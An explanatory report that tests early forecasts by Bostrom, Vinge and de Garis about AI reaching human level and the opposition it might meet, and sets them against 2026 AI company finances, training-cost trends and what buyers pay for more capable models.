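# Will commercial demand carry AI past human level, and how might opposition form?

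## What is the question, and who first answered it?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do mental work, such as translating a letter, reading an X-ray or writing software. Companies develop these systems to sell, including to armed forces. Some researchers have long expected machines to equal people at most of this work and then overtake them. Besides the technical question of whether engineers can build such machines, there are two questions about markets and politics. Will customers keep paying for improvements past human level? Will people who fear the result organise in time to prevent it? Forecasters have been answering these two questions since the late 1980s.

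The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, predicted that profit and military demand would carry AI up to human level despite any resistance, and that serious political opposition might form only then. He wrote the paper in 1997, when the fastest supercomputer performed 1.5 trillion operations per second, and most of it is about timing. He estimated that the human brain performs between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations per second. If computers kept doubling in speed every 12 to 18 months, the fastest would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024. Software might follow once neuroscientists understood the basic principles of how the brain learns, which he guessed would take about fifteen years. He then asked whether people would choose to build a superintelligence.

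### Six claims

His answer takes up two paragraphs under the heading "The demand for superintelligence". Together with a remark from the section before it, they come to six claims:

1. Every step towards superintelligence pays. Computer companies invest huge sums in the next generation of hardware and software, and they will continue while they face competition and can make a profit. Customers want what smarter machines can bring them, including better drugs, entertainment and relief from dull or dangerous jobs. Armed forces have their own motive.
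2. The path has no natural stopping point. At no stage can opponents plausibly argue that AI should come this far and no further.
3. Up to human level, the forces behind AI easily overcome whatever resistance they meet.
4. At human level or beyond it, strong political opposition is conceivable, because people may see superintelligence as a threat to the supremacy of the human species, or to its survival.
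5. Improvements become far more valuable once AI reaches human level, so funding rises.
6. A ban would probably fail, because governments would not manage both to agree on it and to enforce it.

The sections that follow test these claims in turn.

Bostrom was more confident in some of the six than in others. He thought one could answer "pretty confidently" that people would choose to develop superintelligence, and he expected the driving forces to overpower early resistance "easily". He wrote only that later opposition was conceivable. His forecast would therefore survive if no strong opposition ever appeared, but it would be wrong if resistance stopped or seriously slowed AI while the systems were still well below human level.

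Bostrom argued that if policy-makers can be sure AI will not endanger human interests, development will continue because nobody needs a ban. If they cannot be sure, he thought it might well continue anyway, for two possible reasons. People may not think it bad for machines to gradually displace biological humans. Or they may think it bad but fail to prevent it, because short-term profit, curiosity, ideology and the desire for the powers a superintelligence would give its makers are too strong for a collective decision to succeed. Bostrom did not establish how strong each of these motives is, and he supported neither reason with a historical case of a technology that governments had banned or tried to ban.

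Public opposition could form at human level even though AI products have no stopping point there. Each new version is a little better than the last and earns a little more, so no version is obviously the one to refuse. But human level changes what people have to fear, since a machine that equals its owner may soon surpass them. Whether people will notice a threshold they cross in small steps is a separate question.

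The rise in funding is part of Bostrom's larger argument that the interval between human-level AI and superintelligence might be short. He expected human-level systems to help build better ones, which would then help build still better ones. This is the idea behind automated AI research, the use of AI to design and improve AI. He also pointed out that developers can copy a skill from one machine to another without repeating the training, which nobody can do with people. Even with no progress in software, a few doublings of hardware speed would make a human-level machine think much faster with the same abilities. If he was right about the short interval and about when opposition forms, opponents would have little time to organise.

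Bostrom's six claims concern the order of events and what drives them, so they could be correct even if his forecast of dates is much too early. In a 2008 postscript, he put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50 percent, and explained that he had meant to set out the case for an early arrival without denying that there was a case against it.

### Two companion forecasts

Four years earlier, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) had taken a harder line on prohibition in *Technological Singularity*, which he presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium. He expected greater-than-human intelligence to arrive between 2005 and 2030. He called its arrival the Singularity, a point past which existing ways of predicting the future no longer work. He drew on the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 had described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could surpass any person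 at every intellectual activity, including designing even better machines.

Vinge accepted that none of this might happen. The brain might be far more powerful than most computer scientists supposed, in which case hardware progress would level off before matching it. But he thought that if the Singularity was possible, it would come, even if every government in the world understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it". He expected competition to drive it, because each advance in automation gives an economic, military or even artistic advantage to whoever has it. A country that forbids the advance only ensures that someone else gets it first.

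This reasoning has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all held back, yet each does better by going ahead whatever the others do. It assumes that someone else is always able and willing to proceed. The argument would not apply if every capable developer obeyed a prohibition and could see the others obeying it, but Vinge did not think that likely. He applied the same logic to safety, arguing that rules strict enough to restrain a superhuman machine would also make it less able than an unrestrained one, so competition would favour the more dangerous model. He thought people could still perhaps influence how the Singularity began, though he was unsure what the right nudge would be.

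Vinge and Bostrom disagree about what opposition could achieve. Vinge thought fear would make no difference at any level of AI capability. Bostrom thought it might produce strong political opposition once AI reached human level, but he gave reasons to expect that opposition to lose.

Hugo de Garis, a researcher who worked on building artificial brains, gave opposition a much larger role. In *What If AI Succeeds?*, de Garis (1989) predicted that the question of which species should be dominant on Earth would dominate global politics in the twenty-first century. He called the machines "artilects", short for artificial intellects, and asked for a world conference about them. In *The 21st. Century Artilect*, de Garis (1990) considered a worldwide ban. He thought it would need a world state with the power to enforce it, and he doubted that one would exist within his time frame of 20 to 50 years.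 He also expected military powers to say that they could not risk stopping, in case the other side built smarter robot soldiers.

By 2008 de Garis had described, in *The Artilect War*, how he expected opposition to grow. Companies sell household robots and other products that become smarter every year, and customers start to ask whether the robots will become as smart as people, whether humanity should set an upper limit on their intelligence, and whether anyone can stop the trend. The debate spreads from technical specialists to the general public. As the gap between machines and people narrows, political parties form around three positions: "Cosmists" want to build artilects, "Terrans" oppose building them, and "Cyborgs" want to become artilects themselves by adding components to their brains. As alarm turns to panic, opponents assassinate the heads of AI companies and burn or sabotage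 robot factories. Finally, the Terrans try to seize power and exterminate the other two camps, the Cosmists fight back, and the war kills billions of people late in the 21st century.

De Garis thought the Terrans would face two forces, which resemble the ones in Bostrom's paper. He expected artificial brains and intelligent robots to become the world's largest industry, which would then be very hard to stop. He expected military momentum to be even greater, because neither the American nor the Chinese defence ministry could let the other get ahead.

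The evidence for the later stages is thin. De Garis reached his figure of billions of deaths by extending a curve of deaths in major wars since Napoleon. As evidence that the public would divide about evenly, he cited votes at his own talks, where between 40 and 60 percent of the audience usually favoured building artilects, or godlike machines. But people who attend such talks are not a representative sample of the public. Readers can still compare the early stages with the record of the 2020s without accepting his prediction that they end in war.

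His timing also differs from Bostrom's. In his account, the Terrans must act before artilects are built, because artilects would easily defeat them. Opponents who reason this way have to organise while machines are still less able than people, which is when Bostrom expected resistance to be weak. Which forecast is closer to the truth depends largely on whether real opponents look that far ahead or react only to what they already see.

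### Why human level is a region

The answer depends on what "human level" means. Human-level AI does most intellectual work about as well as skilled people do. Narrow superhuman AI outperforms the best people at one kind of task, such as reading scans or driving. Superintelligence greatly outperforms the best people at nearly all intellectual work. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence explicitly includes scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. It excludes companies and the scientific community, which can do things no individual can but are worse than one person at many tasks, such as holding a conversation.

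AI reaches human level at different tasks in different years, and even at a single task it can take years to go from beating most people to beating the best. Vinge wrote in 1993 that chess programs already played better than almost all people, but Garry Kasparov, the best player in the world, did not lose a match to IBM's Deep Blue computer until 1997. Chess programs kept improving after that, while no machine of the time could carry on an ordinary conversation. Whether AI has reached human level therefore depends on the task and on whether it is compared with average, skilled or the best people.

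This complicates the forecast, because Bostrom wrote of "human equivalence" as if it were a single point, with easy progress before it and possible opposition after it. If AI passes human level over decades, one trade at a time, we have to ask separately for each market, such as medical scans or driving, whether buyers will pay for performance above that of a skilled person. Opposition may be just as scattered, since radiologists, lorry drivers and mathematicians would face superior machines in different years, and there might be no single moment that alarms them all.

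### AI in December 2026

The question now arises because of large models, programs whose behaviour depends on an enormous set of numbers called parameters or weights. Training is the computation that produces a model by adjusting those numbers, and the developer pays for it before the model earns anything. Inference is the computation a finished model uses each time it does work for somebody, so its cost grows with use. Revenue from that use helps pay for training the next model, and much of the commercial argument depends on this investment loop.

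Developers measure and price the use of models in tokens, each of which is roughly a short word or part of one. In *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, the economist Aleh Tsyvinski (2026) used records of about two quadrillion tokens (two million billion) from more than 400 models. He took these to be 2 percent of world consumption, which would put the world total near 100 quadrillion. More than half of the tokens in the records went to agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps instead of answering one question.

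A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time, so a model can stop being a frontier model within months. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. This matters for any ban because a company can switch off a model that runs only on its own computers, but it cannot recall copies that others have downloaded.

These models' abilities are very uneven. In mathematics, they have helped to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about the distribution of prime numbers that had gone unproved since Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859. It is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a prize of $1 million (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's model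 Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. A day later, the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified that the proof is correct (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate check at the University of Waterloo, which compiled all 175,187 files without errors.

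*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a *Quanta Magazine* account in which an expert guided Claude through months of repeated work on the proof. The account contrasts this with 377 mathematical results that OpenAI, a rival company, released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. Alpöge published no version of the proof for human readers because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

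People still lead at work that calls for judgment. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports new tests of public models by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. METR rates each task by how long people took to do it. On its original set of tasks, the length of task that frontier models could complete doubled every four months. The new tests include longer and more open-ended work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), one task was to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers found none of the models' designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

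Two tasks are a small sample, and METR's own staff judged the designs, but there is a reason to expect the pattern. Developers have improved models at mathematics and programming through reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards a model when it succeeds. The method works well where a computer can check the answer, but it is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as when a scientist chooses a new line of research. AI research also involves such choices, so the weakness affects some of the work that AI would have to take over before it could improve itself as Bostrom described.

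## How does income from AI products pay for more capable models?

Bostrom's first claim was that every step towards superintelligence is profitable. So far, investment in AI has far exceeded profit. OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, lost more than a dollar for every dollar of revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Its rival Anthropic made a modest profit on some measures, but it has promised to spend several times its yearly sales on computing power. Customers pay part of the cost of each new model, and investors and lenders who expect much larger sales later pay the rest.

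### From one model to the next

The loop begins when customers pay a monthly subscription or a charge for the tokens they use. Their payments cover some of the company's costs. The sales also persuade investors that more will follow, and investors can provide far more money than customers do. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took $16.3 billion from customers and $110.8 billion from financing, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter article on the company's listing documents.

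The company then turns the capital into computing power, either by buying chips and building a data centre or by renting capacity from a firm that has already done so. Anthropic has mostly rented. Its capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as chips and buildings) was only $482 million in the half-year, which Tully (2026) noted with surprise in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*. The landlord buys the chips and other equipment, which account for around 80 percent of a data centre's cost, and recovers the money through the rent. Much of the investment behind Anthropic's models therefore appears in the accounts of Microsoft, Amazon and other suppliers. Anthropic has now begun to buy some of the chips itself.

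Next the company divides its computing power between serving customers, which is called inference, and developing the next model. According to *AI in 2030*, a 2025 study by the research group Epoch AI that Google DeepMind commissioned, inference had been taking 60 to 80 percent of the computing power at large developers. Even a company short of capacity has a reason to keep training, because a better-trained model needs less inference to reach the same quality of answer. In Epoch AI's example, a company that uses 1 unit of computing for training and 100 for inference could get the same results with 10 units of each, reducing the total from 101 to 20. Development also involves many experiments besides the final training run. Epoch AI estimated that computing makes up about half of the cost of developing a model, and that researchers' pay is the largest other item.

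The last step, from a better model to more sales, is the hardest to measure. OpenAI released GPT-6 in September 2026 to a warm reception, and its third-quarter revenue was almost 50 percent higher than the second quarter's. On 17 November it released GPT-6.2, which several early testers disliked. At the end of November its annualized revenue was about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier and 20 percent below the company's plan. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that attributes the stagnation at least partly to the new model.

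The dates fit that explanation only loosely. GPT-6 went on sale in the last month of its strong quarter, and GPT-6.2 had been out for two weeks when the flat two months ended. Comparing the two models gives better evidence. According to the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, in *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), GPT-6.2 won 5.9 percent of what developers spend on building models into their own software, against 23.9 percent for GPT-6 at the same stage. Customers compare each model with the others on sale, so a company can improve its product and still lose business. Anthropic had a similar experience in the third quarter, when its sales grew 45 percent after more than doubling in the quarter before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown partly to models that users disliked and partly to stronger competition from OpenAI.

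Mowshowitz also reads the listing documents as a plan to shorten the loop. On this reading, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI build better AI, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. Bostrom described this possibility in 1997, and Anthropic is now raising money on it.

### What customers pay for and what investors advance

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public, gave outsiders their first detailed view of the company's accounts. According to Parekh's summary, revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025. Spending on computing and infrastructure to develop and serve models fell from $2.51 per dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 to 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. In that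 quarter Anthropic made $974 million on revenue of $11.6 billion, its first operating profit in the six quarters the document covers.

The same document reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, one of the largest half-year losses any company has recorded. Most of the loss, $72.4 billion, involved no spending and came from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). The notes became more valuable as the company did, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss. The operating loss for the half-year was $693 million. Tully calculates that free cash flow, the cash left over from operations after capital expenditure, was about $3.45 billion.

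Anthropic's revenue from customers therefore now roughly covers its day-to day spending, and the money from investors is for future spending. By the end of June the company had raised $141.1 billion in total and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. But it had also signed seven computing contracts worth $630 billion, and it must pay about $441 billion of that, or 70 percent, whether or not it uses the capacity. Parekh, who counts more broadly, puts the commitments at about $800 billion. Even $441 billion is more than six years of sales at the third-quarter 2026 rate.

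Anthropic's customers have made no matching commitment. Many pay by usage and have no multi-year contract, according to *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026). Amazon, Google and Microsoft invest in Anthropic, sell it computing power, compete with it and run the online marketplaces through which nearly half of its sales pass. Some of the money they invest returns to them as computing fees and sales commissions, so their investments are weaker evidence of outside demand than the sums suggest.

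OpenAI also depends on outside money to cover its current costs. OpenAI's audited results for 2025 show revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. The journalist Ed Zitron obtained the results, and the *Financial Times* verified them. Close to half of the costs were payments to Microsoft.

Parekh and Mowshowitz give Anthropic's results for the third quarter of 2026, and the Chinese financial site 金融界 gives OpenAI's for the same quarter in *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026).

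| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $16.8 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth since the second quarter | 45% | almost 50% |
| Adjusted operating result | profit of about $1.8 billion | loss of $10.9 billion |
| Adjusted result as a share of revenue | 11% | −109% |

"Adjusted" results leave out the shares a company gives its staff as pay. These cost OpenAI $2.6 billion in the quarter, and *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) includes them in its figure of $13.5 billion for the loss. OpenAI is losing less on each dollar of sales than in the second quarter, when its adjusted margin was −150 percent, but its total loss is still growing.

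"Annualised" revenue is what a company would bring in over a year if it kept selling at the pace of a short period, sometimes a single month. When a business is growing fast, this figure is far above its actual sales. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at $9 billion at the end of 2025, almost twice its sales for that year.

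OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027. The 2026 figure is 80 percent more than it forecast at the start of the year. A source told Forlini that OpenAI has $130 billion on its balance sheet. If all of that is available to spend, it would last about three years at the 2026 rate.

Anthropic's investors expect its business to grow to many times its present size. In May 2026 they valued it at $965 billion. PitchBook (2026), a private-investment data company, calculated that this price made sense only if Anthropic's revenue reached $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, five to seven times the annual rate in the third quarter of 2026. In November Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering ever, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. By 4 December the shares were trading 45 percent above the offer price.

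### Coding and office work pay most of the bill

Software became the first big market, though it was not among Bostrom's examples of what customers would want. PitchBook estimates that about 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses. Parekh credits the company's growth to two agents, Claude Code for programming and Claude Cowork for office work. Claude Code reached $1 billion of annualised revenue within six months of its launch in 2025, and Futurum Group later put the figure above $2.5 billion.

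OpenAI started by selling to consumers and has moved toward selling to businesses, which now supply more than half of its revenue. ChatGPT has over 100 million paying users, and their subscriptions presumably account for most of the rest. Advertising brings in about $3 billion a year, or 6 percent of revenue.

These accounts do not list medicine, defence and transport separately. Since OpenAI does single out advertising and cybersecurity as growing businesses, the omission suggests that the other sectors are small, but the evidence is weak because a hospital or defence ministry that buys access to a model counts as one more business customer. Specialist companies also sell driving systems and medical software, but their income does not pay directly for the next general-purpose model. For now, the income that OpenAI and Anthropic use to build new models comes mainly from programmers, office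 workers and chatbot subscribers.

AI research consists largely of writing and testing software, so customers who pay for better coding agents are also paying for skills needed to automate AI research. Their money can help build superintelligence even if they don't want it or have never thought about it.

A small number of buyers supply much of the income from AI products. Five customers accounted for about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. In data from Ramp, a company that manages business spending, the top 1 percent of spenders provide about 80 percent of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from businesses (Roytburg, 2026, *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*). Funding for more capable models is therefore sensitive to decisions at a few firms. But most firms have barely started to spend. Half of the 500 largest American companies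 pay Anthropic $100,000 or more a year, which is less than 0.1 percent of those customers' expenses.

### When does a new model pay for itself?

A simple example shows why sales have to grow so fast. Suppose a model costs $10 billion to develop and the company sells it at a gross margin of 50 percent. Gross margin is the share of each sale left after the direct cost of providing the service, which here is mainly inference. PitchBook estimated in June that Anthropic's was about 44 percent, so the assumption is a little generous. The sales needed to recover the development cost are:

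sales needed = development cost ÷ gross margin

Each dollar of sales leaves 50 cents towards the model's $10 billion cost, so the model must bring in $20 billion that the company would not otherwise have earned. If a better model overtakes it after six months, it must bring in that money within those six months. Suppose the next model costs $30 billion and also has six months. It must bring in $60 billion. If it brings in only $40 billion, that leaves $20 billion towards the cost, and the company must raise the other $10 billion from outside capital.

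For comparison, Anthropic's sales from April to September 2026 came to $28.4 billion, at least $20 billion more than in the previous six months. Anthropic could have met the first target if new models were responsible for the whole increase, which is a generous assumption. No AI company has come near the second target.

Costs may not triple that quickly. Epoch AI found that the cost of training the leading models had grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year, or about 1.6 every six months. At that pace, the model after a $10 billion one would cost $16 billion and need $32 billion in sales. A model also needs less income each month if it stays competitive for longer. A $30 billion model would have to earn $10 billion a month over six months, but only $5 billion a month over a year.

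Competition makes "extra" sales difficult to define. If a company with $40 billion of sales would lose half of them to a rival by not improving its model, a new model that merely keeps its customers is worth $20 billion in sales. The $10 billion was well spent for that company, even though its revenue has not grown. It may not have been well spent for the industry as a whole, since each developer can spend $10 billion to keep customers whom the others are spending $10 billion to win. Vinge argued that each government must go ahead because others will. The same argument applies to companies here, and it explains why they may keep spending when the industry's total return is poor.

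### Could spending keep growing until 2030?

Epoch AI projected what would happen if existing trends continued. The computing power used to train leading models had grown by a factor of four to five each year since 2010. At that rate, the largest models of 2030 would take about 10²⁹ operations to train, a thousand times as many as the largest models of 2025. The chips and buildings for one training run would cost around $200 billion, and the run would need gigawatts of electricity, close to the average demand of a large city. Each model's share of that cost would be much lower, in the billions of dollars, because a company uses the same chips for many other jobs before they wear out.

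Epoch AI found no single obstacle likely to stop this growth before 2030. Developers might use up the public stock of human writing before 2027, but they could train on images, video and model-generated text. Spending plans already supported the trend until about 2028. AI companies' revenue had been roughly tripling each year, and if that continued, revenue would exceed hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030, enough to justify the investment.

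The study named three likely causes of a departure from the trend. Society might change how it manages AI development if investors lose confidence or governments regulate tightly. Chips or electricity might run short, which local resistance to data centres could worsen. Or AI might automate a large part of its own research and development, which would change how developers turn computing power into progress.

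Epoch AI argued that computing power could stay on trend as long as investment kept growing, and it called investment a key uncertainty. Its work is good evidence that physical limits need not halt the loop before 2030, but much weaker evidence that people will go on paying, because that part of the argument extrapolates from a few years of revenue growth to a period when the sums are far larger.

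Forecasters have so far underestimated AI companies' revenue. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compares 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. He reports that superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion of annualised revenue by the end of 2026. The two companies reached $100 billion by July. The scenario *AI 2027*, which many readers thought extreme, had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion.

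Todd's forecast that frontier AI companies would be earning $225 billion a year by the end of 2026 was probably too high. He named revenue as the one subject on which he might have been too optimistic, and he wrote before the reports of OpenAI's flat autumn. OpenAI's November figure plus four times Anthropic's third-quarter sales comes to about $117 billion. Anthropic may have grown since September, but the gap is wide. The record therefore supports a forecast of fast growth more than any particular rate, but the largest computing contracts depend on the rate.

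### How the loop could break

Falling prices are the most immediate threat. According to the Ramp data, the price that American businesses paid per token fell about 41 percent between March and September 2026, partly because they switched to cheaper models. Suppose the company in the example above cuts its price by 41 percent but its inference costs stay the same. Tokens that sold for a dollar now sell for 59 cents and still cost 50 cents to provide. The gross margin drops to about 15 percent, and the company needs about $66 billion of sales, instead of $20 billion, to pay for the $10 billion model. If inference costs also fall by 41 percent, the margin stays at 50 percent and the sales target at $20 billion, but customers must use about 1.7 times as many tokens to reach it. Developers have to cut inference costs as fast as competition lowers prices, or find many more uses for inference.

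Some sales may help push prices down. Anthropic disclosed that 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who were breaking its rules. Fried reports that some outside experts attribute much of this to distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. The developer earns a little from each question but may end up with a cheaper competitor.

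Investors could also refuse to invest more. OpenAI cut the target of its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion and had raised only about $11 billion by 6 November, according to 虎嗅网. OpenAI has enough reserves to wait, but some of the firms that build data centres do not, because they borrowed before they had tenants. Morgan Stanley considers up to $300 billion of their bonds vulnerable if token prices do not keep up, Roytburg reports. If a model developer rented less capacity, such a firm might default, and its lenders would then charge more to finance the next data centre or refuse to finance it.

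A fall in share prices would also hurt companies whose own sales were healthy, because they would have to sell a larger stake to raise the same amount of money. On 4 December 2026, as investors took in the news about OpenAI, shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, fell 12 percent and shares in the chip designer Nvidia fell 8 percent. Nvidia had other troubles that week, including a hostile Senate hearing, so the news about OpenAI does not explain all of its fall.

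Existing models and chips would survive a crash. New owners could buy the data centres cheaply and keep them running, and there would be users besides the leading AI developers. Epoch AI estimated that the five best-funded developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. A crash would be more likely to hold back the next generation of models. In the downturn that Epoch AI's 2030 study describes, companies cut their spending on training and earn what they can from models close to the ones they already have. AI could then stall below human level at many tasks without any political opposition, a possibility that Bostrom's forecast leaves out.

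One reply is that richer companies would take over. Luu reports in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* that Alphabet, which owns Google, made an operating profit of about $80 billion in the first half of 2026, and Meta, which owns Facebook, made $42 billion. Both companies develop frontier models, and Alphabet's profit for those six months would cover OpenAI's expected cash use for the whole year. If only companies this rich could afford to continue, the work would go on with fewer developers and perhaps slower progress.

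These profits overstate how much cash the companies could spare. Accounting rules spread the cost of a chip over several years, but the buyer usually pays for it much sooner, so a company can report a large profit and have little cash left. The rich firms are also financially exposed to the others. Parekh's list of Anthropic's commitments includes about $115 billion to Google's cloud business and another $161 billion to lease systems built on Google's chips. If Anthropic could not pay, Alphabet would lose one of its largest customers just when it was supposed to be funding the industry.

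Governments could also pay, especially if they believed that stopping would help a rival's military. They can borrow more than any company and do not need a model to earn back its cost in six months. But unlike private investment, government spending needs a legislature's approval, usually every year, and voters can punish a government for how it spends their taxes. State funding would make the loop less dependent on customers, but it would also let opponents of AI use their votes to oppose the funding.

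## Will buyers pay for AI that outperforms skilled people?

Bostrom expected improvements in AI to become far more valuable once machines reached human level, but customers may not value them that way. The price they will pay depends on their alternatives to using the machine, and those alternatives change when no person could do the job instead.

### Two ceilings on the price

Suppose a firm pays a translator $400 to translate a contract. The seller of an AI system that does the job equally well can charge up to $400, because above that price the firm would go back to the translator. This limit is the labour-cost ceiling. It also includes any money the firm loses through the translator's delays or errors, so the seller of a faster or more accurate system can charge somewhat more than the fee. But if the firm only wants to know what it is signing, the seller can't charge extra for a system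 that writes better prose than any living translator.

Suppose a chemical company wants a catalyst that would save it $50 million in energy, and its chemists have looked for one and failed. The company would pay up to the value ceiling, which is the $50 million the catalyst would save. Wages don't limit the price here, because hiring more people wouldn't help.

The most that buyers will pay for a superhuman result can also be low. The best-known payment offered for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was the $1 million Clay prize. Anthropic made that much in sales about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The proof may be worth far more to mathematics, but nobody can charge mathematicians for relying on it.

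Competition usually keeps prices well below either ceiling. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that American consumers get $172 billion a year of surplus from generative AI, the difference between what they would be willing to pay and what they do pay. Supply is also growing fast. According to Epoch AI, the data centres that companies are building could support more AI agents than the United States has workers. Customers therefore compare a frontier model with both a person and the next-best model, which may be nearly as good and much cheaper.

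### An economy with only human tasks

Epoch AI built an economic model that contains the labour-cost ceiling but no work beyond human ability. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates a world economy that invests in computing power, uses it to train and run AI, automates more work as a result, and reinvests part of the extra output. The model ranks all economically useful tasks from the easiest to the hardest to automate. More training moves AI up the ranking, and under the default settings AI can do the last task after about 10³⁶·⁵ operations, adjusted for improvements in software. For every task within AI's reach,

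labour on the task = human workers + AI workers

The number of AI workers depends on how much computing power the economy devotes to the task and how much it takes to match one person.

In GATE, better training lets AI do more kinds of human work and, for a time, makes some of that work cheaper for AI to do. It never lets AI do something that no person can. Once AI can do every task, further training adds almost nothing, and "the compute dedicated to training falls to zero", according to Epoch AI's documentation. Computing power for running AI stays useful because more AI workers still produce more.

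According to its documentation, GATE probably predicts poorly near and after full automation, and there may be valuable tasks beyond human ability that would keep further training useful. The simulation also has a single planner who invests for everyone's benefit, whereas competing companies might keep training after full automation merely to take customers from each other. The fall to zero therefore follows from the model's assumptions and is not a forecast. But it does show that a commercial case for superintelligence needs customers who want work that people cannot do, or who want human work done with fewer mistakes than people make.

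### What fewer mistakes are worth

A buyer who has to put mistakes right can compare two models with a simple formula:

expected cost of a task = price + chance of failure × cost of repair

Suppose one model costs $1 per task and succeeds 80 percent of the time, while another costs $5 and succeeds 95 percent of the time. If a failure costs $10 to repair, the expected cost per task is $3 for the cheaper model and $5.50 for the more expensive one. If a failure costs $1,000, the expected costs are $201 and $55. The more expensive model adds $4 per task and avoids 15 failures in every hundred tasks, so it becomes the better choice once a failure costs more than $4 ÷ 0.15, or about $27.

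The result changes if the buyer can spot a failure at once and simply try again. The cheap model then costs an average of $1.25 per success ($1 ÷ 0.8), and the expensive one $5.26. Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price*, an analyst's note for PitchBook, also counts the cost of completed work, including the expected number of attempts, and concludes that the most expensive tokens often produce the cheapest work. That is more likely to be true where checking is difficult. A programmer whose tests catch every error can run a weak model several times, but a company can't rely on retries if it discovers an error only after a customer has been harmed.

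The same arithmetic gives a price for superhuman reliability. Suppose a skilled person charges $50 for a task and fails 5 percent of the time, and each failure costs the buyer $1,000. The buyer's expected cost is $100 per task. An AI system that fails once in a thousand tasks adds only $1 in expected failure costs, so the buyer could pay up to $99 for it, almost twice the person's fee. If each failure cost $20 instead, the buyer would pay at most about $51. The extra reliability is worth at most the person's failure rate multiplied by the cost of a failure, so buyers have most reason to pay for it in jobs where skilled people make expensive mistakes fairly often.

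Small differences in reliability matter more on long tasks. A system that gets each step right 99 percent of the time completes a chain of 20 steps without error 82 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent per step, it succeeds 98 percent of the time. Agents work through chains like this, which is one reason their users may want accuracy that would be excessive for a single question. But the calculation assumes that no error can be fixed, and an agent that notices and corrects its own mistakes needs less accuracy at each step.

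### Programmers buy near the frontier, and many others do not

The best evidence on what buyers choose comes from records of token use. For *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) collected prices and usage from OpenRouter, an online marketplace where software developers can access hundreds of models. They compared these with company-level records from Microsoft's Azure cloud service. They measured each model's capability with an index that combines eight tests of mathematics, science, programming and other skills.

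In late 2025 the best model scored above 0.7 on this index. The models people used for programming averaged 0.51, the highest of any category, and science came next at 0.47. Trivia averaged 0.37 and translation 0.32. At the 90th percentile of all tokens, the model used scored only about 0.6. Most users had better models available and chose not to pay for them.

Users did not always pay more for higher-stakes work. They paid the most for search engine optimisation (making web pages rank higher in search results), at $1.40 per million input tokens. They paid 17 cents for translation and 16 cents for legal work. The low legal figure is surprising because lawyers' mistakes can be very expensive. But OpenRouter's customers are mainly app developers and young companies, who may be processing legal documents in bulk instead of giving legal advice.

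Open-weight models cost 87 to 90 percent less than closed models with the same score, yet their share of tokens was about 25 percent in December 2025, down from 45 percent in August. Many customers were therefore paying several times as much for something the tests did not measure. Demirer and colleagues suggest that this could be ability the tests miss, or brand, privacy and customer support. If it is mostly the last three, high spending on closed models is weaker evidence of demand for intelligence than it seems.

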